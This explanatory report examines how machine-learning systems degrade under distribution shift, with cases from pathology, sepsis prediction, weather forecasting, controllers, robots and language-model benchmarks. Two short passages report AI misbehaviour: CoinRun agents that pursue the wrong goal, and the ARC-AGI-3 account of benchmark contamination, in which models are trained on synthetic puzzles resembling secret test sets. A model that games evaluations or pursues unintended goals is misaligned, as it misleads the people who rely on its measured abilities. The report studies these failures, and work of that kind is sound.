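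Harder test images can't explain the 16-point gap on FMoW, because the in-distribution score comes from a model trained partly on later images. Accuracy also varied by location. The standard model was right on 55.3% of the test images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, which contributed far fewer training images.

In Camelyon17, tumour and normal tissue are equally common in both the training and test data, and the definition of a tumour stays the same, so the remaining possible causes of the loss are differences in the patients, the scanners and the dyes laboratories use to stain the tissue. Earlier research on similar images points mainly to the stains. At new wildlife cameras, the lighting, background, camera angle and mix of animals all change together, and the iWildCam result does not separate their effects.

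Training methods designed for such shifts gave more evidence about the causes. Group DRO gives the most weight during training to the group with the highest loss. On the data set of online comments, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Comments from that group made up a small part of the training data, so the method could give them more weight. Camelyon17's training data had no images from the new hospital, so Group DRO could only give more weight to one of the familiar hospitals. Accuracy at the new hospital was 68.4%, no better than with ordinary training. CORAL and IRM, which encourage a network to treat all training groups alike, did worse, at 59.5% and 64.2%. Later methods that also used unlabelled images were more successful on Camelyon17 and FMoW, but mostly did not help on the other data sets.

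The loss on Camelyon17 persists when researchers repeat the standard recipe. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a new network of the original type scored 96.6% on new images from its training hospitals, but 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at another, losses of 18 and 29 points.

Many current image classifiers start from pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned from large collections of pictures and captions and can classify pictures without training on the task. According to *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), such models are more robust to distribution shifts than models trained only on the individual data set. But fine-tuning CLIP on a particular task often raises its accuracy under nominal conditions while lowering it under shift.

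Morelli and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning makes CLIP less robust by tracking the features it uses to describe an image, which can correspond to recognisable things such as ladders or red paint. Only 19% of the original features they tracked were still in use after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 43% after averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models, a known way to regain robustness. This fits the idea that fine-tuning discards features that would have been useful elsewhere, but does not prove it, because keeping the fine-tuned model's description of each image close to the original also recovers most of the robustness.

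Some changes of place or time have little effect on performance. *WILDS* also reports no appreciable drop for object recognition in driving images from different locations, or for predicting the ratings of Yelp reviews from new users and later dates.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American company, sells hospital record systems with a built-in model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same formula.

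Researchers usually score sepsis prediction models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of the stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

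Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from external validations of this version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The highest matches Epic's highest figure, so the Michigan result does not represent the model's performance everywhere.

A different share of patients with sepsis can't by itself explain the lower AUC. If only that share changes (a pure label shift), the distribution of scores stays the same among patients with sepsis and among those without it. The AUC, which is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, therefore stays the same too. Something else must have differed, such as the patients, the way staff recorded their care, or the definition of sepsis. The AUC can also depend on how a study evaluates the model, which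 updates its score throughout a stay. A study can use each patient's highest score or treat every update as a separate prediction. Sepsis is also easier to predict once staff have begun to suspect it, because the records may already contain their orders. The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much the model's performance degraded.

The share of patients with sepsis affects how useful the alerts are. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, 38% of the alerts are correct, compared with only 14% in a hospital where 2% have it. The AUC is the same in both hospitals, but staff in the second would probably have a much lower opinion of the model.

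Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, trains on local data and uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Even the lowest is close to Epic's best figure for the old version, and all are much better than most of the earlier results. Training on local data probably helped, because it makes a hospital's own patients in-distribution. But the type of model and the labels changed at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to local training. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false, so the researchers recommend that every hospital run its own validation.

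### Changed labels and shortcuts in tissue images

Causes are easier to separate in pathology images, because researchers can change the hospital while keeping the definition of a label fixed. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, compared eight large pretrained image networks, most of them built for pathology. He kept the networks unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their features. He trained on each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals and tested on each of the others, which gives 20 pairs. Every hospital contributed 20,000 images, half of them with tumours, and labelling did not differ between hospitals.

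Koyun also built pairs in which the meaning of a positive answer changed between training and testing. In one, the classifier was trained on two types of bowel polyp and then tested on finding tumours in lymph nodes. He measured its calibration error, which is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual proportion of positives. If a classifier gives 100 images a 90% probability of being positive and only 50 of them are, its calibration error on those images is 0.4.

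More training examples made the predicted probabilities more accurate when only the hospital changed, but less accurate when the classifiers were moved from polyps to lymph nodes. The extra examples had made the classifiers better at a distinction that did not apply to lymph nodes. As Koyun increased the training labels from 1% of the data to all of it, the calibration error of four of the largest networks on lymph nodes rose from about 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

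The tissue type also changed in that pair, so the new labels may not be the only cause. The other pairs of data sets showed the effect weakly or not at all. The effect depended most on how well the classifier could still rank the new images. When its AUC on them was below about 0.85, additional training labels made calibration worse in 86% to 88% of cases. Above that level, they made it worse in 1% to 8%. The threshold comes from one type of classifier with one fixed setting, so it is not a general rule, but it suggests that collecting more data from the old hospital helps only while what the classifier learns there still predicts the labels of the new images.

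A model can also fail on images that look ordinary because it relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. The clinicians' notes on the X-rays were one such shortcut. In pathology, the colour of the stain can reveal which hospital prepared a slide. If hospital A supplied mostly kidney tumours and hospital B mostly lung tumours, a network can classify many training slides correctly by identifying the hospital from the stain. If A later sends a lung tumour, the network is likely to classify it as a kidney tumour, although both A's stain and lung tumours were common in its training data. This change in the relationship between stain and tumour type is called a correlation shift.

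*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) looked for this pattern in ten publicly available networks. The hospital was easier to predict from the networks' features than the cancer type or the organ. When a classifier built on these features got the cancer type wrong, it was typically because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same hospital. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a lower score at a new hospital, which unfamiliar stains alone could cause. The hospital affected some networks' features more strongly than others, so the problem depends at least partly on how developers train the networks.

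### Cyclones that the training data left out

Weather researchers can test extrapolation more directly by deleting a type of event from the training data and checking whether a model can forecast it. Traditional forecasting systems calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Learned weather models instead train on decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines historical observations with a physical model.

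Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, trained several versions of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model. They trained one version on all the data and another with every cyclone in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step hurricane scale, removed. They then tested both on category 5 cyclones from later years.

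The version trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast them accurately. Its training data included many weaker storms, but it didn't generalise from these to much stronger ones. Its global weather forecasts were about as accurate overall as the full version's, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean region, such as the North Atlantic, from FourCastNet's training data, the model still showed some skill in forecasting category 5 cyclones there. It had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. They later found a similar result with another learned model, GraphCast, which forecast eight days ahead the heavy rain that hit Dubai in April 2024, although the rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for that region. They attribute this to comparable storms elsewhere in the world.

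The two experiments suggest that a learned model may be able to forecast a storm that is unprecedented in one place if its training data contain similar storms from elsewhere. They give no reason to expect this if no storm of comparable strength has happened anywhere.

Weather models can forecast an event poorly because it behaves unusually, even if it is not unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared forecasts of cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, did better overall than the physical models but worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. We can't tell from this comparison whether the rarity of such storms was the cause, because nobody removed them from the training data. The model may instead represent sudden turns badly.

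### Record-breaking weather and newer models

*Physics-based Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-breaking Extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the main physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on events that broke the previous records in the data. The physical forecast had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind. The learned models forecast too few records, and the further a temperature exceeded the old heat record, the more they underestimated it.

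Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that many results that look like a failure to extrapolate come from an unsuitable comparison. Each of those learned models gives a single forecast and is trained to keep the average error low, which favours a middle value when the future is uncertain. A single run of a physical model gives one possible course of the weather, which can be extreme.

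Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44 degrees, and the local record is 43. A model that minimises average squared error forecasts 41, so it never forecasts a record. A single physical run that gives 38 or 44 at random predicts half of the records, but also raises a false alarm on half of the days that reach only 38. Neither forecast contains more information than the other about which temperature will occur.

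A probabilistic model can say that both outcomes are equally likely. Forecasters score such predictions with the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the temperature that occurred, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a single forecast the score equals the absolute error. If the temperature reaches 44, the forecast of 41 scores 3. The random physical run also scores 3 on average, because its error is either 0 or 6. The forecast that gives each outcome a probability of 50% scores 0.25 × 6, or 1.5.

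Wessel and colleagues compared probabilistic learned models with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physical forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. The learned models gave clearly better forecasts of extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, in every region and forecast period considered. They also missed fewer records. The advantage remained after the researchers statistically corrected the physical ensemble, and weather station measurements confirmed it.

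The two studies tested different models with different scores, so they don't contradict each other. The comparison of probabilistic models is more relevant to someone choosing a forecast today, at least for heat, but it doesn't cover record cold or wind. It also doesn't overturn the finding about the missing cyclones, because a temperature that breaks the record in one country may be common in another.

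The newer models also do well on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational learned models improved on ECMWF's ensemble in several respects, and their relative advantage in CRPS was larger near cyclones than globally. The advantage should have been smaller near cyclones if unusual conditions always hurt learned models more than physical ones. However, the models' training data included strong cyclones, so the test shows how well they forecast rare events of a kind they were trained on.

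Errors in the training data can make forecasts wrong even for familiar events. ERA5's grid cells, about 31 kilometres wide, are too coarse to capture the strongest winds around a cyclone's eye, so its storms are often weaker than the real ones. The operational models kept a distribution of storm strengths close to ERA5's, even though their developers had trained them further on more detailed ECMWF data. A model could therefore reproduce ERA5 perfectly and still forecast winds that are too weak. A test against ERA5 alone would not detect this error, so *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also checks the forecasts against the positions and strengths that weather agencies work out after each storm.

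## What happens to learned controllers, robots and simulation models?

If a learned controller steers a car slightly too far to the left, its camera has a different view a moment later. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the model's outputs influence its later inputs. A simulation is also a closed loop if a network calculates each step from the result of the previous one. An X-ray classifier does not normally work in a closed loop, because mislabelling one X-ray does not change the next one.

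### Why errors can compound

Let e_t be the distance between a system's actual state and its correct state after t steps. Suppose that the model adds an error b at each step, and that the system multiplies any existing deviation by a factor a:

e_{t+1} = a · e_t + b.

If a is below 1, old errors shrink with each step. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the deviation never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 1. With a = 1 and the same b, the errors add up to 10 after 100 steps. With a = 1.1, the deviation after 100 steps is about 13,800.

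A learned model can make this worse because its error often grows in states unlike those in its training data. If the error rises by c for each unit of deviation, then

e_{t+1} = (a + c) · e_t + b.

With a = 0.95, b = 0.1 and c = 0, the deviation settles at 2. With c = 0.1, the combined factor is 1.05 and the deviation exceeds 260 after 100 steps. The model is equally accurate in familiar states in both cases, so it would score the same in a test on recorded data from those states.

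A controller can keep its errors from compounding by measuring the system's state at every step and correcting its earlier mistakes, which keeps the combined factor below 1.

### A network that ended a simulation in two steps

Engineers often train a network, called a surrogate, to replace a slow calculation. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) tested one in a simulation of a collapsing star. The network replaced the calculation of how neutrinos and matter affect each other, which the simulation runs in every grid cell at every step. On held-out data, its predictions of the electron fraction, a main quantity, had an R² of 0.98, where 1 means perfect prediction. But it crashed the running simulation within two steps.

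The immediate cause was the network's error in predicting the energy of the matter. The true energy change per step was exactly zero in 59% of the logged cases and tiny in the rest, while the network's typical error was about 5,500 times the typical change. The simulation calculates density partly from energy, and an energy error of 5% was enough to make the density fall by a factor of about 100. Thümmler and Kuroda therefore had the network predict the electron fraction and the entropy, and used the exact equations to calculate the energy from them. The simulation then ran for 102 steps.

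After that, it failed through slow drift. It reached states that were 73 times further from the nearest training examples than real states were from each other. Entropy rose to 62, although it never exceeded 7.8 in the real data. Training on more real data didn't help, because no real star passes through such states. Thümmler and Kuroda had more success when they collected the states the simulation reached, calculated the correct answers for them and retrained the network.

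| Version of the network | Steps before a crash |
|---|---|
| Predicts everything | 2 |
| Energy comes from the exact equations | 102 |
| Also retrained on states that the simulation reached | 557 |
| Also penalised for amplifying changes in its own earlier outputs | 1,086 (median of five runs) |
| Needed for this phase of the collapse | 53,203 |

The last version ran for 2,625 steps on its first trial, but five retrained copies ran for only 666 to 1,862. The software that evaluates the network can also affect how long a simulation runs. Two programs ran another network with identical parameters, and their outputs agreed to within rounding error on each call. Yet one simulation passed 2,000 steps, while the other always crashed at step 293.

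Retraining on visited states also did not carry over to a later phase, after the star's core rebounds, where it reduced average survival from 64 steps to 6.

A simulation can also go wrong without crashing, so counting only crashes can miss failures. In one run, the network handled only 0.12% of the cells and the exact calculation handled the rest. The run completed all 6,000 steps, but the density at the star's centre ended 19.9% below its correct value. After the first few hundred steps, the error grew in a nearly straight line, as in the case a = 1 above.

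### Why low prediction error need not mean good control

Thümmler and Kuroda compared fourteen networks to find out whether errors on held-out data predicted survival in the simulation. After allowing for differences in training data, the rank correlation between error and survival was close to zero (−0.04). Without this adjustment it was +0.73, so networks with larger errors tended to last longer. This correlation reflected a difference in training. Some networks had trained only on the two densest cells of the star, and others on 128 cells from its whole radius. Those with narrow training had larger errors on the common test set and also survived longer.

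With only fourteen networks, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.04 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship with prediction error remains possible. However, a developer who picked the network with the lowest error would have chosen one from the group that crashed sooner.

Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) give a clearer example in *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, because they changed only the training data. Their controller adjusts the power of a laser moving over a steel plate to keep the plate's peak temperature between 760 and 800 K. At each step, a network predicts the temperature over the next five steps for different power settings. The controller applies the first setting of the best plan, measures the temperature and plans again. A detailed physical simulation replaces the real plate.

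Halilovic and colleagues trained two networks on 320 simulations each. The first network's simulations used only smooth laser paths, such as spirals and parallel lines, while 40% of the second's paths had many sharp corners. They tested both networks on two familiar types of path and on a diagonal path that neither had seen. The table gives the typical prediction error under randomly varying power, followed by the largest amount by which the true temperature exceeded 800 K under the controller.

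| Path | Training paths | Prediction error | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | Smooth | 3.7 K | 0 K |
| Vertical lines | With corners | 5.9 K | 5.8 K |
| Spiral | Smooth | 4.9 K | 0 K |
| Spiral | With corners | 8.8 K | 2.7 K |
| Unseen diagonal | Smooth | 13.0 K | 51.1 K |
| Unseen diagonal | With corners | 14.2 K | 1.4 K |

The network trained on smooth paths had the lower prediction error on every path, yet it allowed by far the worst overheating. The diagonal path includes a sharp reversal, where the laser returns to steel it has just heated. There the network predicted a temperature 91 K too low, so the controller didn't reduce the power in time. Random power settings rarely produce a plate that is already near the 800 K limit when the laser reaches the reversal. The controller keeps the plate close to that limit all the time, so the plate is already hot whenever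 the path turns back.

The control loop contributed to this failure by leading the system into states that differed from those in the prediction test. Errors did not need to build up over many steps, because the controller measured the true temperature at every step.

The extra corners in the training data made the controller slightly worse on familiar paths. Halilovic and colleagues corrected this by lowering the controller's temperature limit from 800 to 787 K, which kept the true temperature below 800 K on all three paths. The 13 K margin covers about 95% of the cases in a validation set, counting only errors in which the prediction was too low. But the margin comes from errors on familiar kinds of path, so it doesn't guarantee that the temperature will stay below 800 K on a new kind. It is also small compared with the other network's error of 91 K.

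Some surrogates estimate conditions without controlling anything. Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, trained networks to estimate pressure, temperature and flow in places where sensors can't survive, such as parts of a nuclear reactor. Errors were at most 5% in three simulated systems. These errors can't compound unless somebody feeds the estimates back into the system. The training simulations included these places, so the low errors are mostly evidence of in-distribution accuracy.

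### A spacecraft controller outside its training conditions

Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, compared learned controllers with a conventional one under several off-nominal conditions. Their simulated spacecraft descends from 93 to 10 kilometres and slows from 7,378 to about 150 metres per second, using two flaps and a set of thrusters to control its orientation. The most important angle is the angle of attack, between the spacecraft's nose and its direction of flight in the vertical plane, which affects lift, drag and the loads on the structure. The controller must also follow a commanded bank angle and keep the sideways angle, or sideslip, near zero.

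The conventional baseline is a PID controller, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. For the angle of attack α, it sets the flaps to

δ(t) = f + k_p e(t) + k_i ∫ e(s) ds − k_d α̇(t),

where e is the commanded angle minus the actual one, α̇ is the angle's rate of change, and f is the setting that a model of the spacecraft gives for the commanded angle. The k_p term responds to the present error, the k_i term to errors that have persisted, and the k_d term damps fast movements. Engineers chose the three gains for 21 points along the nominal flight, and the controller interpolates between them.

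The learned controllers used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. One type controlled the spacecraft by itself. An additive hybrid added the network's commands to those of the baseline, while a gain-scheduling hybrid could only multiply the baseline's gains by factors between about 0.5 and 2. The reward put most weight on the angle of attack. Excluding penalties for moving the flaps and firing the thrusters, a 2-degree error in that angle reduced the reward from 1 to 0.14, while the same error in bank angle reduced it only to 0.92.

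Fabisch and colleagues first trained the controllers with varied flight paths but a fixed starting orientation, mass, mass distribution and flap speed. In these nominal conditions, the best learned controllers received a higher reward than the baseline. They had fewer large errors in the angle of attack, although the baseline's error was more often close to zero.

The results changed when the researchers altered one condition at a time:

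- Starting orientation: They changed the starting angles by 1 to 10 degrees. The network that worked alone was much less stable than the baseline, and even small changes could cause trouble. The additive hybrid usually lost less, and the gain-scheduling hybrid was almost as reliable as the baseline.
- Mass distribution: They scaled the spacecraft's moments of inertia by factors of 0.7 to 1.3 and rotated its axes of inertia by up to 30 degrees. Rotation about the vertical axis mattered most, and the baseline coped with it better than the learned controllers.
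- Flap speed: They made the flaps respond more slowly than the nominal 30 radians per second, to imitate a fault. The baseline's performance dropped sharply below 14, but the network that worked alone coped consistently better with slow flaps. The hybrids varied more between training runs, with a median close to the baseline's.

The flap result is a useful exception because the training data contained neither slow flaps nor the new starting angles. Fabisch and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the random actions used for exploration in training had an effect similar to imprecise flaps. Those random actions didn't protect comparably against a new starting orientation.

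### What changes when training includes the unusual conditions

Fabisch and colleagues then trained new controllers with dynamics randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's physical properties during training. They varied mass by up to 20%, the moments of inertia by up to 10%, the rotation of the axes by up to 10 degrees and the starting angles by up to 5 degrees. They also varied the flap speed. They trained each type of learned controller three times and tested all controllers on 100 random combinations of mass, inertia and flap speed. A flight counted as complete if the spacecraft followed the whole trajectory without any angle leaving its safe range.

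| Controller | Flights completed | Median error, angle of attack | Error exceeded 2% of the time, angle of attack | Error exceeded 2% of the time, sideslip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79% | 0.05° | 2.96° | 0.57° |
| Additive hybrid | 93–94% | 0.05–0.07° | 0.59–0.83° | 0.65–0.85° |
| Network alone | 98–100% | 0.10–0.12° | 0.80–0.86° | 1.76–2.03° |

The learned controllers completed more flights than the baseline and avoided large errors in the angle of attack. They had larger errors in sideslip, which counted for less in the reward, and typically used the thrusters and flaps more. The difference in completion rate, 98% against 79%, is too large to be chance, since its margin of error with 100 flights is about 8 points.

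The comparison favours the learned controllers in one respect, because their training covered the varied conditions while the engineers designed the baseline's gains for the nominal flight. A baseline redesigned for the wider range might complete more than 79% of the flights.

Randomisation also brings heavy spacecraft and slow flaps into the training distribution, although they are still off-nominal because the specification hasn't changed. Testing on random combinations from the same ranges therefore resembles an ordinary held-out test. The high completion rates are evidence about spacecraft within those ranges, but they provide little evidence about a rotation of 30 degrees, which the earlier test included and this one didn't.

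The paper is unclear about which flap speeds were used in training. It lists a training range of 12 to 30 radians per second, but also describes training on 25 to 30 and testing on the full range. If these controllers were trained on the narrower range, their success with slow flaps was partly extrapolation.

The order of training conditions could matter a lot. Three controllers that started with the hardest conditions completed none of the 100 flights, although one of them had a median angle-of-attack error of 0.05 degrees, the same as the baseline. Easier schedules did about as well as choosing conditions at random.

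Fabisch and colleagues prefer the additive hybrid for actual flight, even though the network alone completed more test flights. A separate monitor can switch the network off if it detects unfamiliar conditions, leaving the baseline in control.

### From 90% to 17% in a stunt turn

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) reports a much larger loss. The paper tests G-Maneuver, a controller for the J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180 degrees and continues in the same direction facing forwards. G-Maneuver follows a five-phase schedule. The two most important thresholds are the reverse speed at which the car starts to turn and the change of heading at which it begins to straighten. G-Maneuver's developers had refined the schedule on dry asphalt from a single starting condition, and reported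 a success rate of 90.11%.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 trials of a 180-degree turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car completed the turn, to within 10 degrees, in 215 trials (18.7%). The researchers accepted 195 of these (16.9% of all trials) as recoverable, meaning that the car had almost stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second. In 299 trials, the car turned by less than 30 degrees.

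The success criterion also affected which settings looked best. The simulator's built-in score counted any final heading within 25 degrees of 180 as a success, even if the car reached it after the controller had finished. By this score, the best combination was a speed threshold of 18 metres per second and a heading threshold of 105 degrees, with 54.2% success. But the controller never completed the turn at those settings, and the car coasted round afterwards.

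The 1,152 trials covered every combination of four weather conditions, four waiting times before the start, four speed thresholds, three heading thresholds, day or night, and three lengths of run after the turn. Each combination counted equally, however likely it was, so the figure of 16.9% does not estimate how often the turn would succeed on a road. Day or night and the length of the run made almost no difference, so the trials amount to about 192 distinct conditions, each tested six times.

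The two thresholds are settings of the controller. The road doesn't change them, and a finished controller would normally keep its trained values. The results, some calculated from the published figures, vary widely between conditions.

| Condition | Accepted trials |
|---|---|
| Turn starts at 6 m/s | 14.6% |
| Turn starts at 10 m/s | 48.3% |
| Turn starts at 14 m/s | 4.2% |
| Turn starts at 18 m/s | 0.7% |
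| Wait of 0.5 seconds | 0% |
| Waits of 2.5 to 6.5 seconds | 17.0–27.1% |
| Clear or cloudy | 20.1% |
| Rain | 22.6% |
| Fog | 4.9% |

The waiting time is the time between placing the car in the simulated scene and starting the manoeuvre. After half a second, the car was probably still settling on its suspension, which is partly an artefact of the simulator. The fog result is also hard to interpret, because the car was already rolling at 0.49 metres per second in those trials. Rain reduced tyre grip by a third but did not lower the acceptance rate.

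The published numbers allow a rough check of how much these choices matter. At a speed threshold of 10 metres per second, 139 of 288 trials passed. Every trial with the shortest wait failed, so excluding those leaves 139 passes in 216 trials, or 64%. Only 14 fog trials passed in the entire study, so after also excluding fog, between 125 and 139 of the remaining 162 trials passed. That is an acceptance rate of 77% to 86%, even though a third of these trials were in rain and the test was stricter than the original one.

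This range is probably optimistic, because it uses the speed threshold that worked best in hindsight. The paper doesn't state the trained values, but the car's speed peaked at 12.8 metres per second in simulated runs under the original conditions, which makes thresholds of 14 or 18 unlikely. Most of the fall from 90% to 17% therefore seems to come from changed controller settings and unsettled starts. The study gives good evidence that the controller is sensitive to both, but little evidence that ordinary changes in weather make it fail.

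Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried two turns with a real car, at about 6 metres per second. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, meeting the 10-degree criterion both times. With only two attempts, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above 22%. In the accepted simulated turns, peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times that of the real car, but the body leaned only about a tenth as much. The simulated suspension was apparently too stiff, so the simulator's results for forces and rollover need particular caution.

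### Robot arms and the wrong goal

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the arrangement of objects, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the wording of the instruction in a set of simulated household tasks. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and changes to the camera angle and starting position were among the most damaging. Rewording the instructions had little effect because, as further tests showed, the models tended to ignore them altogether.

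A controller can also keep its skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, an agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past it to the end of the level.

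Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the full reward in training, so nothing in the training data separated the two goals. This is a correlation shift, like the link between stain colour and tumour type in the pathology images. A robustness test that measured only how far the agent got would have shown no loss. The failure became less common once some training levels had the coin elsewhere.

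### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog developed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

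Testing one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed this problem. If ten staff could each answer two requests a minute, they would keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue would grow by five a minute and reach 300 after an hour. The waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help too. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Its account explains the failure but doesn't include how many cars stopped or how long they waited, so it doesn't show how common the failure was.

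## Do large language and vision-language models degrade in the same way?

Researchers could hold back one Camelyon17 hospital's images for testing because they knew where every training image came from. People outside the companies that build large language models usually cannot do the same, because developers train these models on trillions of words of web pages, books, code and machine-written text, and most disclose little about what they used. Outsiders can measure how often a model fails a test but can rarely show that the test lies outside its training distribution.

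### What undisclosed training data hide

Test questions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems that were not in its training data and 95% of those that were. If 30% of a benchmark's problems were in the training data, the model scores 70.5% on the benchmark but 60% on a fresh set of equally hard problems. The 10.5-point drop occurs because contamination inflated the first score, though it could be mistaken for degradation.

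Keeping the test questions secret does not fully solve the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle benchmarks for AI, describes how a developer can get around this secrecy by having a model write millions of puzzles similar to the public examples, checking the solutions automatically and training on the puzzles. If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones, they are then in-distribution even though none leaked.

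The foundation believes that this happened to its earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. The puzzles in them use grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. The foundation's prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think contained only the numbers and did not name the benchmark, yet the model's written reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the right colours. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much this raised the score.

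When researchers do not know a model's training distribution, they can instead alter familiar problems, train small models on data they control, or write new kinds of task after the model's training has ended.

### Altered versions of known problems

A model that has learned how to solve a problem should also solve it with different names and numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested this by turning 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates. It reported that 25 language models were less accurate on the new versions, and that adding a single irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%. It concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

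Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the evidence for the main result was weaker than it looked. After they allowed for the correlation between versions of the same problem, only 8 of 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so harder arithmetic may explain part of the change. The eight models had different weaknesses. For example, some lost track of which value belonged to which name, while others made arithmetic mistakes.

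In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost only 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 altered problems when it reasoned step by step.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a more demanding kind of alteration. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and had PhD students write two new versions of each. The simple version needs the same method as the original, usually with different numbers. The hard version has similar wording but needs a different, more difficult method.

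| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen at random sit together. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three also give talks in a random order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle must therefore speak second, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it ignored the speaking order and answered 1/12.

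The hard versions would be harder for anyone, so unfamiliarity does not explain all of o1-mini's loss of about 16 points. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 hard versions that o1-mini got wrong after solving an easier version, and blamed 40% of the mistakes on memorised methods. o1-mini failed the hard version after solving an easier one on about a fifth of all the problems, so memorised methods would account for about 8 points. Because the sample was only 20 mistakes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points.

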